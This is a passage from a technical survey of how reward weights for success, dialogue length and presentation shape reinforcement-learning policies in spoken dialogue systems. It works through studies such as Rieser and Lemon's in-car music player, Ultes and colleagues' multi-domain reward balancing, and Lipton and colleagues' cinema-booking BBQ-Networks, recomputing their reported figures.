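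She defends the method by arguing that the obvious alternative, a reward for task completion alone, would have shown no difference between the strategies, since callers could finish the tasks with any of them.

### A music player built from human choices

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, applied the same idea before any working system existed. They wanted a music player for cars that could speak its search results or show them on a screen. They collected data in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Six "wizards" served 21 people, who operated a driving simulator while they talked to the player. A program deleted words from 40% of the users' utterances before the wizard saw them, to imitate speech recognition errors.

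The wizards often put far too much on the screen, in one case a table of 142 versions of "Layla". In other calls they kept asking questions when they could have shown a short list. Users complained that long lists distracted them from driving, and tended to give longer dialogues lower ratings.

Rieser and Lemon fitted a reward to users' ratings of how easy the task was:

reward = −20.2 × turns + 11.8 × completion + 8.7 × presentation score

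Length has a large weight here. In the researchers' worked examples, a fully completed task earns 118 points, less than the penalty for six turns. The presentation score comes from users' opinions of the spoken and displayed results. The researchers fitted a curve for each medium to relate this score to the number of songs presented. The screen curve peaks at about 15 songs, while the speech curve falls steadily, crosses the screen curve at three songs and is negative from four upwards.

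In one simulated dialogue, the user asks for Bob Dylan and then for "Hurricane". The system reads out the two albums that contain it, the user picks one, and the system offers the song. The dialogue takes four turns, which contribute −80.8 to the reward. Completion adds 118 and presentation adds 67.2, for a total of 104.4.

These weights favor ending dialogues early. If six more turns are needed and success would bring 185 points, as in this example, the inequality p(S + F) > cT makes going on worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 65%. Under the common scheme, the threshold is 30%. The music player could not hang up, because its only actions were to ask for a slot, to confirm one and to present results. Its learned policy mostly confirmed values implicitly, as one would expect with a high turn penalty.

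The turn penalty may also be too high as a reading of the data. The regression explained only 14% of the variation in ratings. With its constant restored and on the original five-point scale, the equation is

rating = 1.58 + 0.12 × completion + 0.09 × presentation − 0.20 × turns.

Most of the wizards' dialogues had more than 14 turns. The equation gives a 14-turn dialogue only 0.4, which is below the lowest possible rating, even with the full 10 for completion from the worked examples and a presentation score of 5. One explanation is that the weights are in standard deviations, as they were for ELVIS. If so, −0.20 is the effect of a typical difference in length between dialogues, probably several turns, but the reward subtracted 0.20 for every turn.

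### Against the average wizard

For comparison, Rieser and Lemon used supervised learning to build a policy that imitated the average wizard. The policy learned to read out up to three results and show four or more on the screen. Supervised learning found no pattern in when the wizards had chosen to present results, so the researchers made the policy do so at random, 48% of the time. They trained the reinforcement learning policy on about 20,000 simulated dialogues and tested both policies on a different simulator. Then 17 people used both policies in 204 dialogues, typing their requests.

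| | Average wizard, simulated | Learned policy, simulated | Average wizard, real users | Learned policy, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 8.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Songs shown on screen | 61.4 | 11.2 | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Reward | −1,741 | 44 | −628 | 38 |
| Task ease (out of 7) | – | – | 4.78 | 5.51 |

The real users rated the learned policy higher on every question, including the timing of results and whether they would use the system in future (p < 0.001 for each). So a reward fitted to conversations with hidden humans produced a policy that people liked in a real system.

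The comparison is less informative about reinforcement learning, because a policy that presents results at random moments is easy to beat. The fitted curves already suggest a simple handwritten rule: list up to three songs aloud, show up to about 15, and otherwise ask another question. The learned policy behaved much like this rule, which the researchers did not test. They say they aimed to measure the improvement over the wizards' behaviour, not to compare the two kinds of learning.

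The gap in reward is also much larger than the gap in ratings. With real users, the difference in length accounts for only 16 of the 666 points between the policies. Nearly all tasks were complete, so the rest must come almost entirely from the lists. In one dialogue, the average-wizard policy displayed 175 blues songs and received −6,577 points, all but 23 of them for presentation. The user gave the display the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 7. The ratings have a lower limit but the curve fitted to them does not, so the penalty for this display was larger than the penalty for 300 turns.

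This did little harm, because any sensible weight would discourage a list of 175 songs. Such a penalty could do harm in a system where a long list is sometimes the only way to finish a task, since the policy would give up the task to avoid the list.

### Fitting the equation again

Rieser and Lemon took the unusual step of checking their reward against the new users' ratings. They fitted the equation again, separately for each policy:

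| Dialogues | Completion | Presentation | Turns | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizards | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 12% |
| Average-wizard policy | – | 0.54 | −0.34 | 55% |
| Learned policy | – | 0.49 | −0.36 | 48% |

The percentages here include a correction for the number of predictors. The weights for length and presentation kept the same sign throughout, and the two equations from the real system are almost identical. The researchers conclude that the reward is relatively stable and that the wizard data gave "a valid first estimate" of what users prefer.

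However, the ratio between the weights affects the learned policy more than their signs do. One turn counted as much as 2.2 points of presentation score in the wizard data, but only 0.6 or 0.7 points in the new data. A policy trained on the new weights might well ask another question to shorten a list where the old weights favoured showing it at once. The researchers also tested how well each equation predicted ratings, both within each set of dialogues and between the two policies, and found average errors of 15% to 18% of the scale. They did not report how well the original wizard equation, which they had used for training, predicted the new ratings.

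Completion disappeared from the new equations because almost everyone completed the tasks, and a regression can't give weight to something that hardly varies. If a designer refitted the reward after each improvement and then retrained the policy from scratch, the new reward would consist of a turn penalty and a bonus for well-sized lists. The policy with the highest return would show about 15 songs as soon as it could, whether or not the user wanted any of them, and a policy that could hang up might do that instead. As a system gets better at completing tasks, its own data become less useful for estimating the value of completing them. Rieser and Lemon suggest updating the reward with ratings from a deployed system, which would be safe only if the designer kept the success term or included enough failed dialogues.

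Weights can change even more when the dialogue manager, the component that chooses the system's actions, is replaced. Hajdinjak and Mihelič fitted equations for a telephone weather service in two experiments, with 76 and 68 users. In both, a person interpreted what the callers said. In one, that person also chose the system's actions, and in the other a program chose them. Both equations predicted the same four survey answers, but they had no predictor in common. When the person chose the actions, the strongest predictor was how often the system said it had no data. When the program chose them, that predictor was not significant, and satisfaction fell as the share of turns in which the system checked earlier information rose. Reinforcement learning also changes how actions are chosen, so its designers should expect some of the same instability in the weights.

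### When length matters only after a while

A linear equation subtracts the same amount for the second turn as for the twentieth. A driver choosing a song may not mind three questions but may resent the eighth. If so, a straight line fitted to ratings penalizes early turns too heavily, and the policy skips useful questions at the start of a call. The line also penalizes late turns too lightly, which gives the policy too little incentive to end a call that drags on. Rieser and Lemon avoided this problem for the number of songs by fitting curves, but they kept a straight line for dialogue length.

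In *Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management*, El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin (2012) repeated an earlier criticism that the linear form has no basis in theory or experiment. They proposed giving each step of a conversation its own reward, inferred from ratings of whole dialogues. Their data were 740 calls to a system that booked visits by telephone engineers, each rated from −1 to 1. One of their algorithms estimates how good each stage of a call is from the ratings of the calls that reached it, and rewards a step by how much it raises that estimate. The other looks for step rewards whose sum comes closest to the rating of each call.

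This can represent a threshold in call length. The researchers split calls that ended without an appointment into two outcomes, those of up to about 12 turns and longer ones, so each could have its own value. The inferred totals differed from the users' ratings by an average of about 0.3 on the two-point scale.

The largest errors came from the measure of success. The system recorded an appointment as booked even when it was not the one the caller had planned, and both algorithms gave these calls high totals although the callers had rated them poorly. Calls that ended with the caller hanging up also got the wrong totals until the researchers added hanging up as a separate outcome. They had not yet trained a policy on these rewards, so it is unknown whether one would have learned to push callers into accepting any free appointment.

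## One reward for six domains

Fitting weights to ratings takes a working system, dozens of users and a questionnaire. Many designers instead took their weights from earlier papers. Paek had objected in 2006 that a system's behaviour is "very sensitive" to the reward, and that designers almost always set the reward by intuition rather than from data. Paek predicted that commercial developers would probably keep the default weights without understanding them, and later wonder why their system behaved as it did. The position paper included no experiment to support the claim about sensitivity.

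The default at Cambridge University, where much of this research took place, was 20 points for success and minus one per turn. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), by Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, describes a flight-booking policy that already received 20 points for a finished booking and lost one for each system action. *Findings from Experiments of On-line Joint Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that learned from real users with the same two weights, plus a small score from the user after each turn. Under this convention, a success is worth 20 turns whether the user wants a restaurant, with three slots to fill, or a laptop, with eleven.

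### Nine settings from one policy

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested the Cambridge weights in six domains: restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, televisions, and laptops. They expected that too high a success reward would give the policy little incentive to avoid irritating actions, such as repeating itself, as long as the dialogue eventually succeeded. If the reward was too low, they expected that the policy might offer something unsuitable before establishing what the user wanted.

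Training a separate policy for every set of weights takes a great many dialogues. Ultes and colleagues instead trained a single policy that received the weights as part of its input:

1. Before each training dialogue, draw a random weight w for success and give length the weight 1 − w.
2. Hold the dialogue, with the weights included in the policy's description of the current state.
3. Award 40w points if the dialogue succeeds, and subtract 2(1 − w) for each turn.
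4. Update the estimated return of each action that the policy took, given the state and the weights.

At w = 0.5, this gives the usual success reward of 20 and turn penalty of 1. For any other w, dividing both amounts by 2(1 − w) keeps the turn penalty at 1 and makes the success reward 20w/(1 − w). The researchers tested the policy at nine values of w from 0.1 to 0.9, which correspond to success rewards from 2.2 to 180. At w = 0.1, even a successful three-turn dialogue has a negative return.

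The learner was a version of GP-SARSA, the best learner in the 18-task comparison by Casanueva and colleagues. It trained on 3,000 dialogues per domain with a rule-based simulated user, and an error model distorted 15% of the user's messages. The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each policy in 300 dialogues per setting. For comparison, they also trained separate policies on 9,000 dialogues per domain, three times as many.

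The formula that Ultes and colleagues used also introduced an inaccuracy. It estimates an action's return as the sum of one part that depends on the state of the conversation and another that depends on the weights. Changing the weights therefore changes an action's estimated return by the same amount in every state. It can make confirming a slot more attractive in general, but it can't add more to the appeal of confirming a doubtful value than a certain one.

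### The plateau and the chosen weights

In all six domains, the success rate stopped rising once the weight on success reached a certain level. This makes sense because once the reward for success outweighs the turn penalties for asking every useful question, a larger reward can't produce more successes. It only makes the penalty for wasted turns smaller relative to the reward.

Ultes and colleagues chose a weight for each domain by hand, based on both success and dialogue length. They aimed for a point on the plateau just inside its edge, in case the shortcut's estimate of the edge was wrong. They then trained new policies in the ordinary way on 4,000 dialogues, some policies with the chosen success reward and some with the usual reward of 20. The turn penalty was 1 throughout.

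| Domain | Slots | Chosen success reward | Success with 20 | Success with chosen reward | Turns with 20 | Turns with chosen reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | 14 | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 5 | 30 | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 6 | 47 | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 6 | 30 | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
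| Televisions | 6 | 30 | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 11 | 47 | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

The laptop policy gained the most, with ten more successes per hundred dialogues for 1.2 more turns per dialogue, or 12 extra turns for each extra success. Success fell only in Cambridge restaurants, the only domain where the researchers lowered the success reward. They call this choice a mistake, caused by a misleading curve that the shortcut produced for that domain. A minimum weight for success would have prevented it.

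The paper's text gives San Francisco hotels the higher reward and San Francisco restaurants the lower one, but its results table reverses them. The table is probably right, because dialogues about San Francisco restaurants became longer, as did those about laptops, the other domain with a reward of 47. Dialogues about San Francisco hotels stayed the same length, as did those about televisions.

Ultes and colleagues report that all six differences in success are statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the smaller ones look less secure. If each percentage comes from 1,500 test dialogues, as the points on their learning curves do, the gain of 2.7 percentage points for San Francisco hotels is only about 1.6 standard errors. The gains for laptops, televisions and Cambridge hotels all exceed three standard errors.

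### Scoring the new policies by the old reward

Changing one number improved most of the policies, which seems to support Paek. The improvement doesn't show, however, that a reward of 20 made a bad policy optimal. One can check this by scoring both policies in each domain with the original formula, 20 points times the success rate minus the average number of turns.

| Domain | Policy trained with 20 | Policy trained with the chosen reward |
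|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | **11.36** | 10.94 (trained with 14) |
| Cambridge hotels | 6.92 | **7.76** (trained with 30) |
| San Francisco restaurants | 3.98 | **4.04** (trained with 47) |
| San Francisco hotels | 5.34 | **5.88** (trained with 30) |
| Televisions | 7.74 | **8.70** (trained with 30) |
| Laptops | 1.42 | **2.22** (trained with 47) |

In all six domains, the policy trained with the larger success reward scores higher even by the old measure, although its lead in San Francisco restaurants could come from rounding. If the learner had found the best policy for a reward of 20, no other policy could have beaten it under that reward. So at least part of the improvement came from easier learning rather than a change in which policy was best. The results for Cambridge restaurants also suggest this, since the policy trained with a success reward of 20 scores 6.0 under a reward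 of 14, while the policy trained with 14 scores 5.8.

The confirmation threshold from the ticket-booking section also suggests that the best policy changed only modestly. If a repair takes two turns, raising the success reward from 20 to 47 moves the threshold from 94.4% to 97.8%. The best policy would then also confirm values that fall between those two thresholds, each of which has at most a 5.6% chance of being wrong. An already optimal policy would need about two such values in every dialogue for the extra confirmations alone to raise its success rate by ten percentage points.

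Much better laptop policies were possible under the usual weights. In the comparison by Casanueva and colleagues, which used the same software toolkit, error rate and reward, a handwritten policy completed 89.6% of laptop dialogues and scored 8.7, while a neural-network learner called eNAC completed 76.6% and scored 6.7. Paek had complained that such comparisons are usually unfair to handwritten policies because nobody tunes them to the reward, but this handwritten policy scored higher even without tuning.

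In that comparison, GP-SARSA completed 68.3% of laptop dialogues, against 44.6% in the weight search after the same amount of training. *Domain Complexity and Policy Learning in Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Papangelis, Ultes and Stylianou, 2017) reported 50.5% after only 1,000 dialogues. All three results used the same toolkit, learner, weights and error rate, so some other detail of the set-up must account for the 24-percentage-point spread, which is more than twice the gain from the new weights.

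The number of slots also affected success. When Papangelis and colleagues reduced the laptop task from eleven slots to six, success rose from 50.5% to 63.8% with the reward unchanged. Across their eight domains, the number of slots explained 75% of the variation in GP-SARSA's success rates. Ultes and colleagues chose the largest success rewards for some of the hardest domains to learn. They treat this as evidence that the right balance depends on the domain, but it could also mean that a stronger signal helps when learning is difficult.

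### How a larger success reward could help a learner

Frequent failures may have made questions look worthless, as with Levin's air-travel system early in training. With a reward of 20 and dialogues of 7.5 turns, the average return is positive only if more than 37.5% of dialogues succeed. With a reward of 47 and 8.7 turns, the threshold falls to 18.5%. If a policy succeeds in a quarter of its laptop dialogues, asking questions would therefore bring a positive average return under the new weights and a negative one under the old.

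The absolute size of the reward may also have mattered. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change which policy is best, but it can change how an algorithm learns. GP-SARSA starts with an estimated return of about zero for every action and treats part of what it observes as noise. A success worth 47 points stands out from that noise more than one worth 20. Ultes and colleagues could have tested this by raising the turn penalty in the same proportion as the success reward, but they did not report such a run.

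*Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture* (2022) compares a plain reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure with two versions of a composite reward, the original and one compressed into the range from 0 to 1. The plain reward gave better results than either version, so the difference in range did not explain its advantage.

Papangelis and colleagues also trained a neural network with much larger rewards, 200 points for success and minus 200 for failure, which they divided by the number of domains in the dialogue. It completed 74.8% of laptop dialogues, far more than GP-SARSA's 50.5%, but only 81.9% of Cambridge restaurant dialogues, compared with GP-SARSA's 86.9%. The network used a different state description and more training data from several domains, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

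### More weight on brevity, fewer good policies

An earlier experiment separates the learner from the weights more clearly. English and Heeman (2005), in *Learning Mixed Initiative Dialog Strategies By Using Reinforcement Learning On Both Conversants*, trained two programs to agree on five pieces of furniture for a room. Each program had its own preferences, such as wanting a lamp if there was a red couch. It could propose an item, accept or reject the other's proposal, or reveal a preference that the proposal violated. Both received the same score at the end:

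score = quality of the furniture − v × number of actions

The researchers varied v, the weight on brevity, up to 0.5. For each setting they trained 66 pairs of policies and counted how many scored at least as well as a handwritten pair under the same weights. Every setting produced some pairs that scored worse, and the share of these pairs grew as v rose.

The published averages show that a careful policy still scored higher than a hasty one under these weights. In the careful handwritten pair, one program proposed items and the other revealed its objections, which gave a quality of 46.89 in 18.44 actions. In the hasty pair, one program proposed and the other accepted everything, which gave a quality of 33.62 in 11 actions. With v at 0.5, the careful pair leads by 37.7 to 28.1. The hasty pair would score higher only if v were above 13.27/7.44, or about 1.8. The extra weight on brevity made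 good policies harder to find at values of v well below that threshold.

Even with v at 0.1, one of the best settings, only 63% of the trained pairs reached the top score of about 44.8. The others chose equally good furniture but took up to about ten more actions. English and Heeman attribute this to the difficulty of training both programs at once, since each has to adapt to a partner that keeps changing. A learner facing a fixed simulated user has an easier task, so the failure rate may be different there. Their remedy was to train ten pairs and keep the best. The pairs chosen this way averaged 44.90, almost the same as the careful handwritten pair's 45.04.

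### What success rates and turn counts can hide

Ultes and colleagues predicted repeated questions and premature offers but didn't count either, and no person used any of the policies. The laptop policy's extra 1.2 turns could have been useful questions, irritating repetition or both. A policy on the far side of the plateau might repeat itself constantly, and the success curve would still be flat.

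A follow-up looked at the actions themselves. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, kept the penalty of one point per turn but divided the reward for a successful dialogue between success and estimated satisfaction. In one version, a successful dialogue earned

20w + 5(1 − w)(q − 1) − turns,

where q is an estimated rating from 1 to 5. A failed dialogue earned only its turn penalties. With w at 1, this is the usual Cambridge reward. The researchers trained five policies for Cambridge restaurants with the same shortcut as in 2017. They then presented each policy with 252 artificial states, in which the system was more or less sure of the food type, area and price range, and recorded its next action at eleven values of w.

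As the weight moved from satisfaction to success, the policies confirmed less, and in many states they asked for a slot instead of confirming it. The policies at the two extremes made different choices in 31% of the states. Average length hardly changed, from 7.67 turns with all the weight on satisfaction to 7.52 with all of it on success, while the success rate rose from 80% to 87%. These averages don't show how many of the choices changed. Ultes and Maier (2020) had already warned in *Similarity Scoring for Dialogue Behaviour Comparison* that two policies can have similar success rates and reach them in very different ways.

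The researchers conclude that proper grounding increases user satisfaction, but the users were simulated and the ratings came from a program trained on 200 expert-rated bus-information calls. In the tourist-guide trial with real people, a policy that confirmed less received about the same satisfaction ratings as one that confirmed everything. The shortcut may also have influenced the pattern. If the learner kept its 2017 form, changing the weights could only make confirming more or less attractive everywhere at once, so it could represent a broad switch from confirming to asking. Because each test state was separate, the method could not show whether a policy would ask the same question three times in a row.

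### When the simulated user changes

The chosen weights also depend on the simulated user. If the user volunteers less information, a successful dialogue takes more turns, and the success reward has to rise in proportion to keep those turns worthwhile. This would shift the edge of the plateau.

Schatzmann and colleagues showed in 2005 how much a policy can depend on its simulator. They built three simulated users from the same 697 COMMUNICATOR calls. The simplest, Bigram, chose its reply based only on the system's last action. The most elaborate, based on Pietquin's work, also had a goal and a memory. They trained a flight-booking policy with each simulated user over 100,000 dialogues, awarding 20 points for filling and confirming all four slots and deducting one for each action.

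The policies were evaluated with the test score used in the flight-booking experiments. The policy trained on the Bigram simulator scored 129.9 there, above the best original system's 108.2, but 62.9 on the Pietquin simulator.

In many states, this policy confirmed a value implicitly, by repeating it without asking a question. The Bigram user tended to answer anyway, because such confirmations usually came with a question in the recordings, and people had answered those turns. The Pietquin user often said nothing, so the policy used up turn after turn waiting for a reply. The reward penalized each of those turns, and the same weights would have discouraged this behaviour if the policy had been trained with a more realistic user, so the fault here was in the simulator.

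All three policies had another fault, which was that they opened by asking for the origin, destination, date and time at once. On average they asked for more than 90% of the missing slots in each turn, while the original systems asked for 24% to 43%. A turn penalty is the same for a question about four slots as for a question about one, so asking for them together is efficient if the user answers everything. Schatzmann and colleagues expected that systems would mishear real callers more often after such a question, and that more callers would hang up. None of the three simulators included this effect, so testing a policy on a different simulator could not reveal the problem.

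Paek cited these results in calling it "essentially cheating" to test a policy on the simulator that trained it. However, policies trained with the better simulators also did well on the poor one, which suggests that a policy that does well on several simulators was probably trained with a good one. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) used this test to compare simulators.

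Changing only the error rate can have a similar effect. Casanueva and colleagues trained a GP-SARSA policy for the laptop domain without recognition errors, then tested it with a 15% error rate. It scored −5.9, worse than the −1 for hanging up after one turn, whereas a policy trained with those errors scored 4.5. The eNAC learner was much more robust. Its policy trained without errors scored 7.3 in the same test, slightly above the 6.7 for the one trained with them.

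The weight search used a rule-based simulator, a type that turned out to be easy. In *GenTUS* (2022), a policy trained on such a simulator succeeded in 78% of dialogues with it, but in only 50% with a neural-network user. A policy trained on the neural-network user succeeded in only 53% of dialogues with that user, so much of the drop came from the neural-network user being harder. *ConvLab-3* (2022) likewise describes a policy that excelled only with the rule-based simulator it was trained on.

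*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019) added human judges to a comparison of six simulators. Every policy had a fairly high success rate on the simulator that trained it, but this did not mean that people were satisfied with it. People preferred the policy with the best average success rate across all six simulators. Testing on several simulators is therefore a useful substitute when a laboratory can't afford human testers, though one experiment with six policies is limited evidence.

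Agents built on large language models have the same weakness. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found that agents trained with simulated users who readily gave information succeeded about 11 percentage points less often when users left some out. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a user simulator on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Agents trained with this simulator did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested on each of nine user models not used in training, though these were also simulated.

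## A cinema-booking agent that never met success

A larger success reward helps a learner only if some of its dialogues succeed. In *BBQ-Networks*, Lipton, Li and colleagues (2017) trained neural-network agents to book cinema tickets, giving them 40 points for success, minus 10 for failure and minus 1 for every turn. A six-turn booking earned 34 points, far more than any failed dialogue. But without example dialogues to learn from, none of the agents ever succeeded during training.

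### Thirty-nine actions and no tickets

The agent had 39 actions. A few were general, such as greeting, thanking, confirming and closing. Each of the others asked for or gave the value of one slot, such as the film, the cinema or the start time.

The researchers adapted the public user simulator that Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016) describe in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*. The simulated user has a goal, such as booking two tickets for *Zoolander 2* at a certain Seattle cinema tomorrow. The dialogue succeeds if the agent answers all the user's questions and books the right tickets before the turns run out. Any other outcome counts as a failure, even if the agent correctly tells the user that no such ticket exists.

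An untrained agent picks its actions roughly at random. Suppose it must ask four questions in any order, then make the booking, then say thank you. If it chooses evenly among 39 actions, it has about a 0.27% chance of using all six within 20 turns, the limit in the simulator's published examples. The order is right in one of every 30 such cases, so about one dialogue in 11,000 succeeds. Simulated recognition errors and badly timed goodbyes lower the chance further. The main experiment had 20,000 training dialogues, so an agent that stayed random throughout would average only one or two successes.

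Levin's air-travel learner had a much easier task, in which random behaviour would have succeeded about one time in four.

### The shortest failure

Failing on the first turn brings −10 − 1 = −11. With these weights, the inequality p(S + F) > cT becomes

50p > T − 1,

where T now counts every turn of the dialogue. The right side is T − 1 because failing at once also takes a turn.

A six-turn booking is worth attempting only if p exceeds 10%, which any competent policy would achieve. With p at one in 11,000, the left side is about 0.005, so not even one extra turn is worthwhile. A failure on the twentieth turn scores −30, and an agent that has never succeeded can raise its return only by failing sooner.

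A larger success reward would hardly have helped. For a random agent that uses all 20 turns, continuing would have the higher expected return only if the reward were over 200,000 points. Even then, the reward could not affect learning until the agent had earned it once.

Lipton and colleagues do not report that their agents hung up. The calculation gives the incentive, which a learner may or may not follow.

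### A hundred dialogues from a poor agent

Lipton and colleagues addressed the problem without changing the reward. Their learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action in each state. It trains on random samples from a memory of past steps, called a replay buffer. Before training began, the researchers put 100 dialogues from a simple rule-based agent into this buffer, a technique they call replay buffer spiking.

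The rule-based agent succeeded 18.3% of the time, so about 18 of the 100 dialogues would have ended in a correct booking. In a sample dialogue, the user asks for tickets to *Zoolander 2* and the agent asks which film. It then asks for the start time, city, date, cinema and number of tickets. Li and colleagues print the code of a similar agent, which asks six fixed questions and never answers the user's, so it fails whenever the user wants to know something.

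This agent performed poorly, but still better than one that failed immediately. With eight turns per dialogue, as in the sample, that requires a success rate above 14%. At 18.3%, the agent's average return would be about −8.9, compared with −11 for an immediate failure.

The examples work because the learner passes credit backwards. If a stored six-turn dialogue ends in success, the network first learns that the final thank-you earned 39 points, which is 40 minus the turn penalty. It then assigns 38 to the booking before it, and so on back to the first question, at 34 (ignoring any discount). Each estimate relies on a frozen copy of the network, which the researchers refreshed twice after every 50 dialogues, so the credit takes about three rounds of training to reach the first turn. After that, asking a question has a much higher estimated return than ending the dialogue.

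Lipton and colleagues found that a single successful dialogue in the memory could be enough to start learning. They infer that the example dialogues help mainly by showing the agent "the very existence of a big reward". This also distinguishes the method from imitation, which the film-search project had used to start training its end-to-end agent. A learner that copied the rule-based agent would succeed about 18% of the time, while the best agent trained from these examples reached 50%.

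With 1,000 example dialogues instead of 100, the agent learned quickly but ended up worse, perhaps because the many mediocre examples kept dominating its training samples. The researchers suggest discarding the examples once the agent is good enough. Li and colleagues describe such a procedure, which empties the memory when the agent reaches a 30% success rate and refills it with the agent's own dialogues.

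### Better exploration with the same weights

Once the examples had made learning possible, the way an agent explored had a large effect. The plain Q-network occasionally took a random action, as is usual. The Bayesian version, BBQN, kept a range of plausible values for each weight. Before acting, it drew one value from each range and took the action that looked best under that draw. It therefore tried actions whose value was uncertain more often than actions it had good evidence were bad.

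The researchers tested both kinds in two settings. In one, all the slots were available from the start. In the other, training began with the essential slots, and the researchers added a new slot every ten rounds after the first 40. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. The rewards for success and failure average 50p − 10, so the difference between that figure and the reported reward must come from turn penalties.

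| Agent and setting | Success | Average reward | Implied turn penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-network, all slots | 26.9% | 0.87 | 2.6 |
| Best Bayesian agent, all slots | 50.3% | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| Plain Q-network, slots added gradually | 35.0% | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Same Bayesian agent, slots added gradually | 68.5% | 17.3 | 6.9 |

In both settings, the Bayesian agent succeeded about twice as often as the plain network under the same reward. The reward weights ranked the agents correctly, so the plain network's low success rate came from poor learning.

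### Were the failures short?

A penalty of 2.6 points per dialogue looks very small when a good booking takes about six turns. It may mean that dialogues ended early, but that depends on how the simulator counts turns.

Li and colleagues' turn counter rises by two with each exchange, one for the user and one for the agent. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018), which describes a later system built on the same simulator, gave 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. One of its agents succeeded in 42.6% of dialogues, with an average reward of −3.84 and an average length of 31.93 turns. The outcome points alone would average 11.12, so turn penalties took away an average of 14.96 points, which is one less than half of 31.93. Nearly all the other results in the same comparison fit this pattern, so the simulator apparently deducted one point per exchange and nothing for the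 last one.

If Lipton and colleagues counted the same way, dialogues with all slots available averaged 3.6 exchanges for the plain network and 5.4 for the best Bayesian agent. The condition 50p > T − 1 does not change, because both options save one point.

These averages include successful dialogues. In a sample dialogue, the Bayesian agent takes six turns to book the *Zoolander 2* tickets. If that is typical of both agents, the plain network's failed dialogues lasted only about 2.7 exchanges on average, and the Bayesian agent's about 4.9. Few of these can have run out of turns, so the agents must have ended most of them by closing, saying thank you or booking before they had the necessary details.

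This is less certain because the simulator code that Li and colleagues print leaves a dialogue's status at "no outcome yet" when the agent closes it, although their text counts every unsuccessful dialogue as a failure. If these dialogues escaped the 10-point failure penalty, the estimate of length would be too low by one exchange for every 10% of dialogues that ended this way. But the agent would have closed those dialogues without a booking, so the figures point to unfinished dialogues under either reading.

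The exemption would also have made closing much more attractive. An immediate goodbye would lose at most one point, and a six-turn attempt would need a success rate above 30%, instead of 10%, to be worthwhile. The plain network's overall success rate was 26.9%, which is between those two thresholds.

Some early endings may have been reasonable. When the database has no ticket that fits the user's request, the dialogue counts as a failure whatever the agent does, and more questions only add to the penalty. A person would want to be told that there was no ticket, but the agent earns no reward for saying so.

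Peng and colleagues' results also include the opposite fault. In one experiment, a plain Q-network had no successes after 100 rounds of training, and its dialogues averaged 39.38 turns out of a maximum of 40. Its average reward was −58.69, almost 19 points worse than the score of about −40 it would have received for failing in the first exchange. The network had learned neither to complete a booking nor to fail quickly, even though its memory had started with 100 example dialogues.

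### A trial with 398 dialogues

Lipton and colleagues then tested six of their trained agents on people from their own institutions. Each person received a goal from the researchers' collection of dialogues, talked to a randomly chosen agent, and rated it from 1 to 5 for naturalness, coherence and ability to complete the task. The test produced 398 dialogues, about 66 per agent.

With all slots available from the start, the Bayesian agent had a significantly higher success rate and rating than the plain network. In the setting where slots were added during training, the researchers compared the two kinds of agent at rounds 40 and 200. At round 40, before any new slots were added, both kinds succeeded in nearly 45% of simulated dialogues, and people found no clear difference between them either. At round 200, the Bayesian agent was significantly better on both success rate and rating.

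The advantage seen in simulation therefore held with human users, at least with colleagues who were assigned goals. The trial is less informative about early endings, because a single rating combined three qualities and the researchers did not report how the failed dialogues ended.

### Changing the reward instead

In some runs, Lipton and colleagues also gave the agent a bonus for steps that taught it something new about how users respond. This bonus does not depend on success, so it encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions even while every booking fails. With all slots available, it raised the plain network's success rate from 26.9% to as much as 38.9%, but it made no significant difference to the Bayesian agent, which already explored well. With slots added gradually, the best Bayesian agent with the bonus succeeded in 71.2% of dialogues, compared with 68.5% without it. No agent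 succeeded without the example dialogues, even with the bonus.

Peng and colleagues' larger rewards make it worthwhile to continue at a lower chance of success. Their condition for continuing is 120p > T − 1, where p is the probability of success and T is the number of turns. A six-turn booking therefore needs a success probability of only about 4%, and one that uses all 20 turns needs 16%, compared with 10% and 38% under the earlier weights. The larger rewards help an agent that succeeds occasionally, but not one that never succeeds, because 120p is still zero when p is zero. Peng and colleagues also kept the example dialogues.

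Another approach is to reward progress that even a random agent will make. *Integrating User and Agent Models* (2017) describes an ordering system that earned its reward for collecting missing slots, such as a drink's cup size and the delivery address. In the cinema task, an agent choosing at random among 39 actions would ask for one of four missing slots about once every ten turns, so it would earn such a reward in most long dialogues.

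The drawback of rewarding filled slots is that the system is rewarded for something other than a booking. If this were the only reward, a system that collected every detail and then ended the dialogue would score as well as one that made the booking. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (2015) points out that changing the reward in this way also changes which policy is best, unlike the restricted kind of addition known as reward shaping. Example dialogues avoid that risk because they change only what the learner has seen.

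## Adding terms for repetition and annoyance

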